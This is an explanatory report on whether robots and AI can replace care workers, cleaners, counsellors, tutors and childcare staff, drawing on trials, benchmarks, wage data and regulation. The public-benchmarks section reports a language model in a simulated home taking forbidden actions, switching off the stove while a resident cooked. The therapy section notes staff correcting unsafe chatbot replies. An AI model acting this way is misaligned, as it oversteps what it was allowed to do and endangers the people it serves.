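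South Korea expects an even sharper shortage than Japan. *An Integrated Analysis of Factors Influencing Acceptance of Care Robots* reports that the number of people who need long-term care there will rise from about 1.1 million in 2023 to 2.6 million in 2043. The country would need 990,000 more caregivers to keep today's ratio of caregivers to clients, but the supply will peak at just over 800,000 in the mid-2030s. With shortages this large, robots that saved some labour would more often make up for missing workers than replace existing ones.

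### Human contact, privacy and independence

The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow argued against robot care in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006). They argue that a care worker's visit is one of the few conversations many older people have in a day, and that a machine that does the worker's tasks removes the reason for the visit. They also argue that a robot cannot care about anyone, so a person who takes comfort from its apparent affection is deceived. The resident who would not eat without the robotic seal shows how strong such an attachment can become in someone with dementia, who may not be able to judge what the robot is.

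The case for using machines in care starts with the discomfort of depending on other people. Some people would rather use a machine in the bathroom than have a stranger undress them. A feeding robot can let someone eat at their own pace, and a bedroom sensor may let a resident sleep without a worker opening the door every two hours. The use of restraints declined in Japanese care homes with more robots, which would be a gain in freedom if the robots caused it. But a bedroom sensor also records when the resident gets up each night. Independence can also be dangerous, as residents with mobility robots had more falls.

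Much of this dispute depends on what a home does with the time robots save. The Los Angeles Times visited a Japanese nursing home whose manager wanted to go from three residents per caregiver to 2.5. Under that policy, robots could give residents more human contact. A home that cut its staff instead would prove the Sparrows right. Fixed fees and deficits encourage managers to cut staff, while competition for residents and the difficulty of keeping workers discourage it. The comparison between robots and human care changes when no worker is available, because a person who waits an hour for help to reach the toilet has lost dignity as well as company.

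Whether older people prefer a robot or a person depends on the task. For *Domestic Robots for Older Adults* (2014), Smarr and colleagues questioned 21 Americans aged 65 or over who lived independently. The participants preferred a robot for chores, fetching things and managing information, but wanted a person for personal care and leisure. This suggests that privacy matters less to them than supporters of robot care assume. The sample was small, though, and the participants had to imagine both the robot and the need for it, as they did not yet need help with washing or dressing.

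Surveys of adults of all ages give mixed results. In a 2013 Japanese government poll, 65% said they would like robots involved in their own care. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of Americans said they would not want a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative. The Japanese poll asked about robots that assist with care, while Pew described one that would be on call day and night. Prices are a poor measure of how much more people would pay for human care, because public insurance pays most of the bill in Japan and residents cannot choose a cheaper home with fewer staff and more machines.

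## Cleaners and household workers

Robots have cleaned floors for more than twenty years. The American company iRobot launched the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, in 2002 and has since sold tens of millions of home robots. Larger machines scrub floors in shops, airports and warehouses. In 2019 Walmart announced plans to have 1,860 of them. An employee drives the scrubber along its route once, and the machine repeats the route by itself, steering around shoppers.

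Floors suit cleaning robots because they are flat and the robot doesn't have to pick anything up. A missed patch does little harm, since the robot will clean again the next day. People still move the chairs and clean the stairs and everything above floor level. If floors take up two hours of a janitor's eight-hour shift, a robot can free at most a quarter of the shift.

### Cleaning a hotel room

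A room attendant in an American hotel typically cleans about 15 rooms in a shift, or one every half hour. Most of the steps involve things that are soft, hidden or different in every room.

| Step | What makes it hard for a robot |
|---|---|
| Stripping the bed | A phone or an earring may be hidden in the sheets |
| Making the bed | Sheets have no fixed shape, and someone has to lift the mattress to tuck them in |
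| Cleaning the bathroom | Surfaces are curved, wet and shiny, and scrubbing takes the right amount of pressure |
| Replacing towels and toiletries | Guests' own bottles stand among the hotel's |
| Clearing rubbish | A scrap of paper may be a receipt that the guest needs |
| Checking the room | Faults include stains, smells, stray hairs and dead light bulbs |

### Why handling objects is difficult

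The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, points out that the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Suction cups are the main alternative. Both work well on boxes and parcels, but neither could put a pillow into its case. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks writes that none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

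Cloth is also hard for robots to handle. Unlike a mug, a sheet changes shape with every pull, and its folds hide the corners that the robot needs next. An early error as small as one misplaced corner can leave a shirt badly folded.

People solve many of these problems by touch. Brooks describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she took four times as long, although she could see the matches as well as before. Each fingertip has about 1,000 touch receptors, which a cleaner uses to feel grit on a bathtub or a phone under a duvet.

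Small failure rates also add up over long jobs. Suppose a hotel room takes 30 steps and one failed step spoils the room. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 74% of rooms (0.99 to the power of 30). At 95% per step, it will finish only about 21%. To finish 99% of rooms, it could fail only once in about 3,000 steps.

These numbers depend heavily on whether the robot can recover from errors. If the 95% robot detected every failure and retried once with the same chance of success, it would finish 93% of rooms. If it detected only half of its failures, it would finish 45%. Retrying can fix some failures, such as a dropped towel, but not others, such as a broken glass.

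### How robots learn from people

Many of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. π0.7, from the American company Physical Intelligence, combines a four-billion-parameter language model with a smaller network that generates the motions, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

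These models learn largely by imitation. In the standard method, a person controls the robot using a virtual-reality headset or a second pair of arms whose movements the robot copies. The person repeats a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, and the network learns to produce similar movements when its cameras show similar scenes. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says the operator cannot feel what the robot touches, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, and is accurate only to within about 1–3 centimetres.

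Teleoperation is also slow, because every hour of data requires an hour with a robot. Researchers can collect demonstrations faster by giving people a hand-held device to use in ordinary homes. *RDT2* gathered more than 10,000 hours this way.

Recording people who do chores with their own hands is faster still. The Californian company Figure makes humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people so that they can work in places built for people. *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership between Figure and Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes, to collect such recordings. According to Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, more than 90,000 people a week now contribute to Figure's dataset, Index, which grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second. At that rate, Index gains 10,000 hours of activity in less than five hours. But a video of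 a hand's movements doesn't show how hard the hand pressed.

### Figure's test in 30 homes

The most detailed results from unfamiliar homes come from Figure. In September 2026 it reported on trials of its robot Figure 03, running a model called Helix 2.5, in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot had learned the three chores elsewhere, without any data from these homes. Figure also checked that the toys, towels and bedding were not in the training data for the chores.

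Figure compared two versions of the model that differed only in whether they had first trained on Index. Each version made 140 attempts at each chore. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026) gives the rules and results. Each time limit in the table is the sum of Figure's per-item limits.

| Chore | Needed for success | Time limit | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
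| Folding towels | Four folded towels in a basket | 12 minutes | 9% | 62% |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 13 to 15 minutes | 5% | 40% |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the top, duvet flat | 4 minutes | 11% | 67% |
| All three | | | 8% | 56% |

Figure gave no credit for partly finished chores and counted an attempt as failed if a person had to step in for safety, as 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* also reports. The gain from 8% to 56% is strong evidence that recordings of people help a robot cope with new rooms and objects.

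But the chores were much easier than a hotel attendant's. Making the bed did not include stripping it, fitting clean sheets or changing pillowcases, and the robot could take three minutes over each towel. Small chances of failure also add up over many steps. If the robot was equally likely to succeed with each of 14 toys, a 40% success rate for the whole room implies about 94% per toy. At that rate, a robot would finish cleaning a hotel room that took 30 steps only about 14% of the time.

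The robot also used a separately trained version of the model for each chore. Figure therefore showed that a robot can do a learned chore in a new home, but not that it can do a chore it hasn't been trained on.

### Other developers' results

Physical Intelligence has worked more on new tasks. *π0.7* (2026) reports that the company's model can recombine skills from different tasks. The model worked with unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folded laundry with a type of robot that had no laundry folding in its training data. The company calls these results the "first signs" of such an ability. In one trial, the robot nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

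According to the same article, even leading systems such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics can manage complicated tasks only if their training covered them, and will probably fail at a task that is new to them.

The American-Norwegian company 1X has focused more on hardware. In July 2026 it presented new hands for its home robot, NEO, that have touch sensors, control how hard they grip and resist water. Vargas (2026) judges in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

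### Public benchmarks

Public benchmarks let outsiders set the tasks and check the scores, though most run in simulation. RoboCasa is a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Its maintainers re-tested one research group's model 30 times on each of 50 tasks, and *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports the results. The model succeeded in 354 of 1,500 attempts, or 23.6%. It moved objects from the sink to the counter 97% of the time but turned off the stove only 13% of the time, and it never fetched toasted bread. *RoboCasa365* (2026) tested other models on the same kind of task, and their common failures included letting go of a bowl just before it reached the microwave.

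*HomeLoop* (2026) tested decision-making more than physical handling. Google's language model Gemma controlled a simulated robot and household devices in one main house and then in ten others. On the same set of tasks, its success rate fell from 60.3% in the main house to 42.0% in the others. Gemma took no forbidden actions in the main house, but in seven of eight new homes it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking.

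For *Cleanly-DINO* (2026), a research team tested its own model by having a real robot wipe ketchup, mustard and barbecue sauce off a wooden table and two kinds of tablecloth. In a survey with 60 responses, people rated before-and-after photographs on a five-point scale, giving the robot 3.64 and humans who had wiped the same surfaces 4.39. On a dark tablecloth with a floral pattern, the software marked the whole table as dirty.

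None of these studies tested Figure's or Physical Intelligence's newest models, so the low scores do not contradict the companies' results. They do support a conclusion from Figure's test, that a robot's success in a familiar room is weak evidence that it will succeed in an unfamiliar one.

### Humanoid robots in paid work

Manufacturers shipped an estimated 16,500 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). Almost all came from China. Most humanoids are used for research, display, or early factory and warehouse work, so shipments are a poor measure of how much work they do.

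In a ten-month pilot at BMW's South Carolina factory in 2025, the robot Figure 02 placed sheet-metal parts for welding. According to BMW figures reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. It worked roughly three-quarters of a full-time worker's hours. BMW also added safety barriers and partitions, so the robot handled rigid parts in a structured environment. Those conditions are very different from the ones in a bedroom.

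Agility Robotics, whose humanoid Digit moves goods in warehouses, listed its shares in November 2026. According to Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, the company's first disclosures show that Digit can work longer between charges, but its relatively high cost is still an obstacle.

Makers of home robots advertise lower prices.

| Robot | Price | Availability |
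|---|---|---|
| NEO, from 1X | $20,000, or $499 a month | First US deliveries planned for 2026 |
| Memo, from Sunday Robots | $20,000 | Test version planned for the end of 2026 |
| Optimus, from Tesla | As low as $20,000, as a target | Public sales possible by the end of 2027 |

The robot NEO comes with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert for chores it cannot manage. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO in October 2025, an operator controlled it throughout, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Prazak also reports that it needed several minutes for simple chores in practical tests.

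Promotional videos are a poor guide to how much robots do alone. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers and found that only three, all from Figure, were labelled as showing a fully autonomous robot.

Laundry folding is closer to a commercial service. Weave Robotics uses Physical Intelligence's software to fold clothes for customers in laundromats and homes. At one laundry business, its robot ran without human help 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Remote specialists step in when it gets stuck. Physical Intelligence had no revenue in October 2026, when investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion, according to Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026).

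Whether such a service can be profitable depends largely on how much of the time an operator controls the robot. Suppose an operator earns $12 an hour and the robot takes three times as long as a cleaner. If the operator controls the robot all the time, replacing an hour of a cleaner's work costs $36 in operator pay, more than twice what an American hotel housekeeper earns in an hour. If the operator controls it 8% of the time, the same work costs $2.88, plus the cost of the robot and of keeping operators on standby.

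### Can video teach touch?

Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, thinks that companies such as Figure and Tesla are training their robots on the wrong data. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record those signals and keep the parts that matter to people. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Human dexterity depends on touch, so a robot that learns from video alone misses some of the information it needs. Brooks also doubts that networks are learning the right thing. Most learn to turn each moment's sensor readings into an action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

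He expects even minimally dexterous humanoids to take more than ten years to become profitable. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics also rejects the idea that more training data is the answer. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that methods that worked for language do not work for robots.

Developers have responded by reporting progress. Figure found that Helix 2.5 improved steadily as the amount of Index data grew. Holson had proposed a list of tests as a "robot Olympics", and Brooks cites them as examples of what humanoids can't do. Physical Intelligence took up these tests and reported in December 2025 that it had solved a series of very difficult handling tasks by giving its latest model extra training.

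In Figure's 2026 results, recordings of people clearly helped robots in new homes, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view of learning from people. The results don't settle the argument about touch, because Holson had already said that towels need little force, no feeling in the fingers and only rough precision, and much the same is true of toys and pillows. Another of his tasks, hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and fastening a button, would be a harder test.

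The hardware has meanwhile moved towards Brooks's position. Figure 03 has fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* lists their signals among the model's inputs. 1X has added touch sensors too. The two sides still disagree about how much touch data robots need and whether anyone can collect it on the scale of video. Like Figure and 1X, Brooks has money at stake, because he co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

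Robots may learn some cleaning tasks, such as picking up towels and straightening duvets, mainly from video, but scrubbing a bath or fitting a tight sheet will probably require them to sense force. A robot that could do only the first kind of task would leave a hotel attendant most of the work of cleaning a room.

### Jobs and pay

The United States had about 2.4 million janitors and building cleaners in 2024, with median pay of about $36,000 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau expects their number to grow slightly by 2034. Employers had more than 800,000 maids and housekeepers on payroll in 2023, with median pay of about $16 an hour. That count leaves out the self-employed and people who work directly for a household.

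The International Labour Organization estimated in 2021 that 75.6 million people worldwide were domestic workers, including cooks and carers as well as cleaners. About three-quarters were women, and about four-fifths worked informally, without the protection of employment law or social security. On average, domestic workers earned just over half as much as other employees.

Exposure to robots varies among cleaners. Vehicle and equipment cleaners rank 13th of 774 occupations in the exposure index by Sartor and colleagues. Cars are rigid and have fairly similar shapes, and automatic car washes have cleaned them for decades.

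Low pay protects cleaners from expensive machines. NEO's subscription costs about $500 a month, as much as 31 hours of a housekeeper's work at $16 an hour. A household that pays a cleaner $30 an hour for three hours a week spends about $390 a month, so it would lose money on the robot even if NEO could do all the cleaner's work. But most housework is unpaid, and many buyers may want a robot to save their own time, in which case it wouldn't displace anyone.

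Teleoperation could displace cleaners before robots become autonomous. A company could hire operators in a lower-wage country to clean homes in a richer one. Workers in Manila already help shelf-stocking robots in Japanese convenience shops when the machines get stuck. If the robot is slow, the wage gap would have to be large. In the earlier example, an operator who controlled the robot the whole time would have to earn less than about $5 an hour to undercut a housekeeper earning $16.

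### Strangers' eyes in the home

A remote operator sees through the robot's cameras, which may show children, medicines, bank letters or someone getting dressed. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, notes that NEO's early dependence on operators has raised doubts about privacy. 1X has said that owners must approve an operator's session and can put rooms off limits and blur people. Salvador advises buyers to find out when an operator connects, what the robot records and how the company uses the recordings.

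Robot vacuums have already led to a breach of privacy. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that private images from test versions of the Roomba had reached social media, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot, the Roomba's maker, had sent the images to a contractor whose workers labelled them to train software, and some of those workers shared them online. The people in the test had agreed to let the robots record them, but not to have the images shared online.

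A human cleaner sees the same rooms but usually doesn't record them. A robot company has a reason to keep its recordings, because it needs them to make the robot less dependent on operators. An owner can agree to that in an app, but a dinner guest may not know that anyone is watching.

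## Counsellors, teachers and childcare workers

Counselling and tutoring are mostly conversation, which a language model can attempt without a body. Robots' clumsiness therefore gives counsellors and tutors little of the protection it gives many cleaners and care workers. In the index by Sartor and colleagues, education is much more exposed to language models than to robots. Childcare is different because it also involves lifting, feeding and changing children.

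People might keep these jobs because AI does the work worse, because customers want a person even when AI is as good, or because the law requires one. Better models would remove only the first reason.

### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College began developing the chatbot Therabot in 2019. It uses cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change how they act on them. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the team's study as the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI.

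Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 American adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave 106 access to the chatbot Therabot and put 104 on a waiting list. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after eight weeks, scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by 7.93 points among users and 4.22 points among people on the waiting list. People without the chatbot therefore improved more than half as much as users did. Dartmouth's headline figure, a 51% average fall in depression symptoms, does not subtract the waiting list's improvement.

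The remaining difference was substantial. Researchers often express such differences as an effect size, the gap between two groups divided by the standard deviation of their scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For anxiety, Therabot's effect size was 0.84 after four weeks and 0.79 after eight. For worries about weight, it was 0.82 and 0.63 at the same points.

Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, compares the results with those of the best outpatient therapy. But the trial had no group treated by therapists, and the participants knew whether they were getting treatment. They may also have been unusually open to AI.

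Staff checked Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so if Therabot answered every message once, staff intervened about once per 1,000 replies. Reading 260 replies at 15 seconds each would take 65 minutes per participant, compared with the six hours the average participant spent on the app. Supervision on this scale needs far less labour than therapy, but a company that left it out would be selling something the trial did not test. Michael Heinz, the first author, says no generative AI system is ready to work in mental health without supervision.

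### Smaller effects in later trials

Later evidence is less encouraging. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials. The average effect size for depression was 0.21, but it was not clearly different from zero under one of the statistical methods. For anxiety it was 0.14, which could be due to chance. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months. If scores on the depression questionnaire that Therabot's users filled in have a standard deviation of five points, an effect of 0.21 is a difference of about one point.

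*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, another meta-analysis, found a larger effect on depression (0.40) but almost none on anxiety (0.03).

Comparing a treatment with a waiting list can make it look better or worse than it is, because people often improve without treatment. In *Anna vs. Judith*, 102 adults with social anxiety used one of two AI therapists or waited. Both AI groups had improved after four weeks, but neither was clearly doing better than the waiting group, because that group had improved a lot too. A month later, one of the AI groups was doing better than the waiting group.

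Few patients may want a chatbot while they wait for a therapist. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports that only 99 of the 625 people invited from a London waiting list agreed to try the chatbot Wysa. Average depression scores changed by almost the same amount with Wysa (2.62 points) as without it (2.59), but the trial was too small to show whether Wysa made a difference.

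### Chatbots against human counsellors

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of a chatbot with people. The trial randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to the chatbot Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, Kai's users had improved more than the therapy groups in anxiety and well-being, but the difference in depression was too small to be conclusive. Among students who started with clinical levels of anxiety, 56.5% of Kai's users fell below the clinical threshold, compared with 10.4% of those in group therapy. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by the same team, reports very similar results from what appears to be the same trial.

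The human therapy in this trial was a weak comparison. Anxiety rose as much in the therapy groups as on the waiting list. Each group had about 20 members and met for 90 minutes a week, or four and a half minutes per person. Kai's users spent an average of 82 minutes a week discussing their own problems, whenever they wanted. The trial shows that individual attention from a chatbot can work better than a small share of a psychologist's attention, which matters to a university that can't afford anything better. Licensed clinicians also supported Kai by reviewing conversations that its software flagged as risky.

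*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a trial of a narrower task. Patients in a nine-week online course received written comments on their exercises about once a week, either from a person or from an OpenAI model whose drafts a psychologist checked. Patients with AI feedback finished 1.15 points worse on a 68-point scale than those with human feedback. The true difference could be anywhere from 3.6 points in AI's favour to 5.9 points against it, so the trial could not establish that AI was as good. Patients who received no feedback did about as well as either group, so the feedback may have contributed little, whether it came from a person or the model.

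A chatbot based on an earlier model, GPT-3.5, did worse in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with psychology and psychiatry undergraduates who had three months' training. Neither group of clients clearly did better than people who had no counselling, but clients of the human counsellors felt that they had benefited more and described the counselling as more flexible and emotionally supportive. Both groups had been told, and believed, that their counsellor was an AI, so a preference for people cannot explain the difference.

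The best result for AI comes from Limbic, a company that sells AI software. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, had 227 people take part in live sessions with a language model, the same model plus Limbic's software, or a licensed therapist. Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts without knowing which was which, and rated the models with Limbic's software above the therapists. Transcripts leave out tone of voice and silence, which a therapist may use well, and a high score for one session does not mean that the client recovers. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, describes research in which chatbots showed a great deal of empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to the individual.

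None of these trials measured recovery after months of one-to-one sessions with an experienced therapist, which is what many people mean by therapy. For short courses and written exercises, AI may already be about as good as the help most people can get. There is no good evidence that this is true for long treatment of severe illness, and most of the trials excluded people at risk of suicide.

### The same words with a different label

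Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested whether people value a reply more when they believe a human wrote it. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI wrote sympathetic replies to people's emotional experiences, and the researchers labelled each reply as coming from a human or from AI. People rated the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Those who suspected that the supposed human had used AI gave lower ratings. The difference between the two labels came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

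This is strong evidence of a human premium, because the quality of the writing could not have caused the difference. It also suggests that the premium is larger for sympathy than for practical advice, since "I'm so sorry, that must hurt" loses much of its value if nobody is sorry, while a breathing exercise works the same way whoever suggests it.

PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* reports a similar pattern with therapy excerpts. Readers rated ChatGPT's responses as more empathetic than real therapists' until they learned that a machine had written them.

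Telling patients that a human writes their feedback may affect their first impressions more than their recovery. Hlynsson and colleagues told some patients the truth about who wrote their feedback and misled others. Before treatment, 74% of the people they screened rated human feedback as more credible. Yet what patients were told made no detectable difference to their symptoms or to their bond with whoever was helping them. The deception only partly worked, though. At the end, patients who had been told that a human was writing rated their confidence in this at 46.5 out of 100 on average. The comparison was also too small to rule out a modest effect.

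Preferences can also change with use. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. According to the study's full title, AI support shifts preferences even when people don't choose it.

McBain and colleagues (2025) found in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* that about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21, and 22% of those aged 18 to 21, had asked AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. More than nine in ten of those who had asked found the advice helpful. These figures are compatible with a strong preference for people, because a teenager with no therapist is choosing between a chatbot and nobody.

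### Laws that reserve therapy for people

In August 2025 Illinois passed a law that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for notes, scheduling and similar support, but AI may not make treatment decisions by itself or talk with clients as their therapist. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials.

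Other states have followed. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) counts six states with laws on the subject, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. Moen included only laws whose official text he could read, and Utah's law regulates mental-health chatbots without banning them. Another 12 laws require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer users in crisis to help.

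California's legislature considered a similar bill in 2026. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, wants AI to support clinicians but not to practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*). The bill would require a licensed professional to validate advice from AI (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*).

The main arguments for such laws are about safety and responsibility. Therapists can lose their licence for harming a client, a penalty that can't be applied to a chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Staff had to correct some of Therabot's replies even after years of development with psychiatrists.

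Opponents of a ban on AI therapy point to the shortage of therapists. Jacobson says the United States has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A ban could also remove supervised products that have some evidence behind them, while leaving people free to confide in unsupervised general chatbots that aren't sold as therapy. The trials support requiring human supervision better than they support a complete ban, because nearly all the positive results came from systems that people monitored.

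A supervision requirement would not protect many jobs, though. Written feedback in online CBT takes a therapist about 20 minutes per patient each week. In the trial by Hlynsson and colleagues, the psychologist who checked the AI's drafts did not change any of them. If a check takes two minutes, a psychologist with 30 hours a week could look after 900 patients instead of 90.

### How well AI tutors teach

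In teaching, AI has done best at explaining a subject and correcting mistakes. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Half studied a topic at home with an AI tutor while the other half attended a class with group exercises, and the following week they swapped. The median score rose from 2.75 points before the lesson to 4.5 with the AI tutor and 3.5 in class, and most students with the tutor also spent less time. But the experiment covered only two lessons, tested students immediately and took place at a highly selective university. The instructors had also given the tutor step-by-step solutions.

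An AI tutor's effect on learning depends heavily on how it behaves. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students practise maths with one of two versions of GPT-4 or without AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without it. Many had asked the chatbot for the answers. A version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and neither raised nor lowered exam scores.

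Most results with younger or poorer students come from programmes that kept an adult involved. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports that Nigerian students who spent six weeks in a teacher-guided after-school programme with Microsoft's Copilot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test than a comparison group. That group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional time.

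AI can also change who is able to tutor. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave human tutors live suggestions from a language model. Their students became 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and students of low-rated tutors became 9 points more likely. The software cost about $20 per tutor a year. An employer could use such a tool to get better results from its current tutors or to hire cheaper ones.

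### Motivation, supervision and custody

A lesson only works if the student does it. In *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), Laurence Holt examined studies of well-known online maths programmes and found that the benefits usually applied to the roughly 5% of students who used them as much as the developers recommended. The Harvard students had a course to pass, but a bored 12-year-old can close the laptop, and part of a teacher's job is to notice and do something about it.

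Schools also keep children safe while their parents work. If software taught a class of 25 for two hours a day, an adult would still have to be in the room, but the school could use a lower-paid assistant instead of the teacher for those hours. If a teacher costs $45 an hour and an assistant $20, the swap saves $50 a day, or $9,000 over a 180-day year. That is $360 per pupil, before paying for the software.

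Some private schools have reorganised the job along these lines. At Alpha School, which started in Austin, Texas, pupils spend about two hours a day learning academic subjects from software. Adults called guides motivate them and run workshops for the rest of the day. David Game College in London opened a class in 2024 in which about 20 teenagers use AI to study for national exams and three "learning coaches" support them. Both schools are expensive. Alpha has charged $40,000 a year in Austin, and David Game has charged about £27,000 for its course.

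Alpha says its pupils learn twice as fast as others, based on their progress in standardised tests. This is weak evidence about the software, because parents who choose and can afford such a school differ from other parents, and the pupils also get a lot of adult attention. A lottery for places would allow a fair test, as lotteries have for other oversubscribed schools.

The law protects school teachers more than tutors, since anyone can sell tutoring, with or without AI. American states generally require public-school teachers to hold a licence, and a 2024 California law requires the instructor of a community-college course to be a person.

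### Childcare and the counting of adults

Childcare workers supervise children and give them physical care that no machine can provide. They change nappies, feed babies who turn away from the spoon, and separate fighting toddlers. The difficulties are similar to those of dressing and moving an older person, but toddlers also run off and put things in their mouths. Cots that rock a crying baby and monitors that track breathing do small parts of the work, but a person still has to respond to the alarm.

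Even a capable robot would save a nursery little under present rules, because the law limits how many children each adult may look after. The table shows the limits in England and at childcare centres in Texas.

| Child's age | England | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 4 | 8, or 13 with a qualified teacher | 18 |

American childcare workers earned a median of about $15.40 an hour in 2024. At that wage, Texas's limits on the number of children per worker imply at least $3.85 in pay for each hour of a baby's care and 86 cents for a four-year-old's. If a machine made it safe for one worker to look after five babies, the cost would fall to $3.08 per baby, but the centre would lose its licence for exceeding the limit. A machine can save money only on work the limits don't cover, such as cleaning, cooking and paperwork.

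Limits on the number of children per worker exist because one adult can carry only a few babies out of a burning building, and because parents cannot see what happens during the day. The limits are also expensive. Hotz and Xiao (2011) estimated in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets* that allowing one fewer infant per worker reduced the number of childcare centres by about 10%. Some of the children whose centres closed probably went to carers in private homes, where the rules are often looser.

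Liability would discourage nurseries from relying on machines even if the law changed. If a child choked, a court would ask who was watching, and an owner who had relied on a camera could lose the business. An insurer would probably refuse to cover that risk.

### Which explanation has evidence in each job

| Job | AI does it worse | People prefer a person at equal quality | The law requires a person |
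|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Unclear for mild problems; untested for long treatment | Strong evidence for emotional support, but no sign yet that it affects recovery | In a few American states |
| Teaching | Not for some lessons; yes for motivation and supervision | Little direct evidence | In most public schools, but not for tutors |
| Childcare | Yes, for nearly all physical care | Untested, as no machine offers equal care | Yes, through staff ratios |

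Private tutoring is the least protected of these services. It involves little custody or physical care and requires no licence. A student who only wants help with homework has little reason to pay a person, but one who needs somebody to make them study still has a reason to.

### Employment in the three groups

The clearest job losses so far are in homework help. Chegg, an American company that sold answers and study support to students, cut 388 jobs, or 45% of its staff, in October 2025. It blamed AI and a fall in visitors from Google, which had begun to answer questions itself. Chegg was more like an answer book than a tutor, so its decline is stronger evidence that AI can replace instruction than that it can motivate students.

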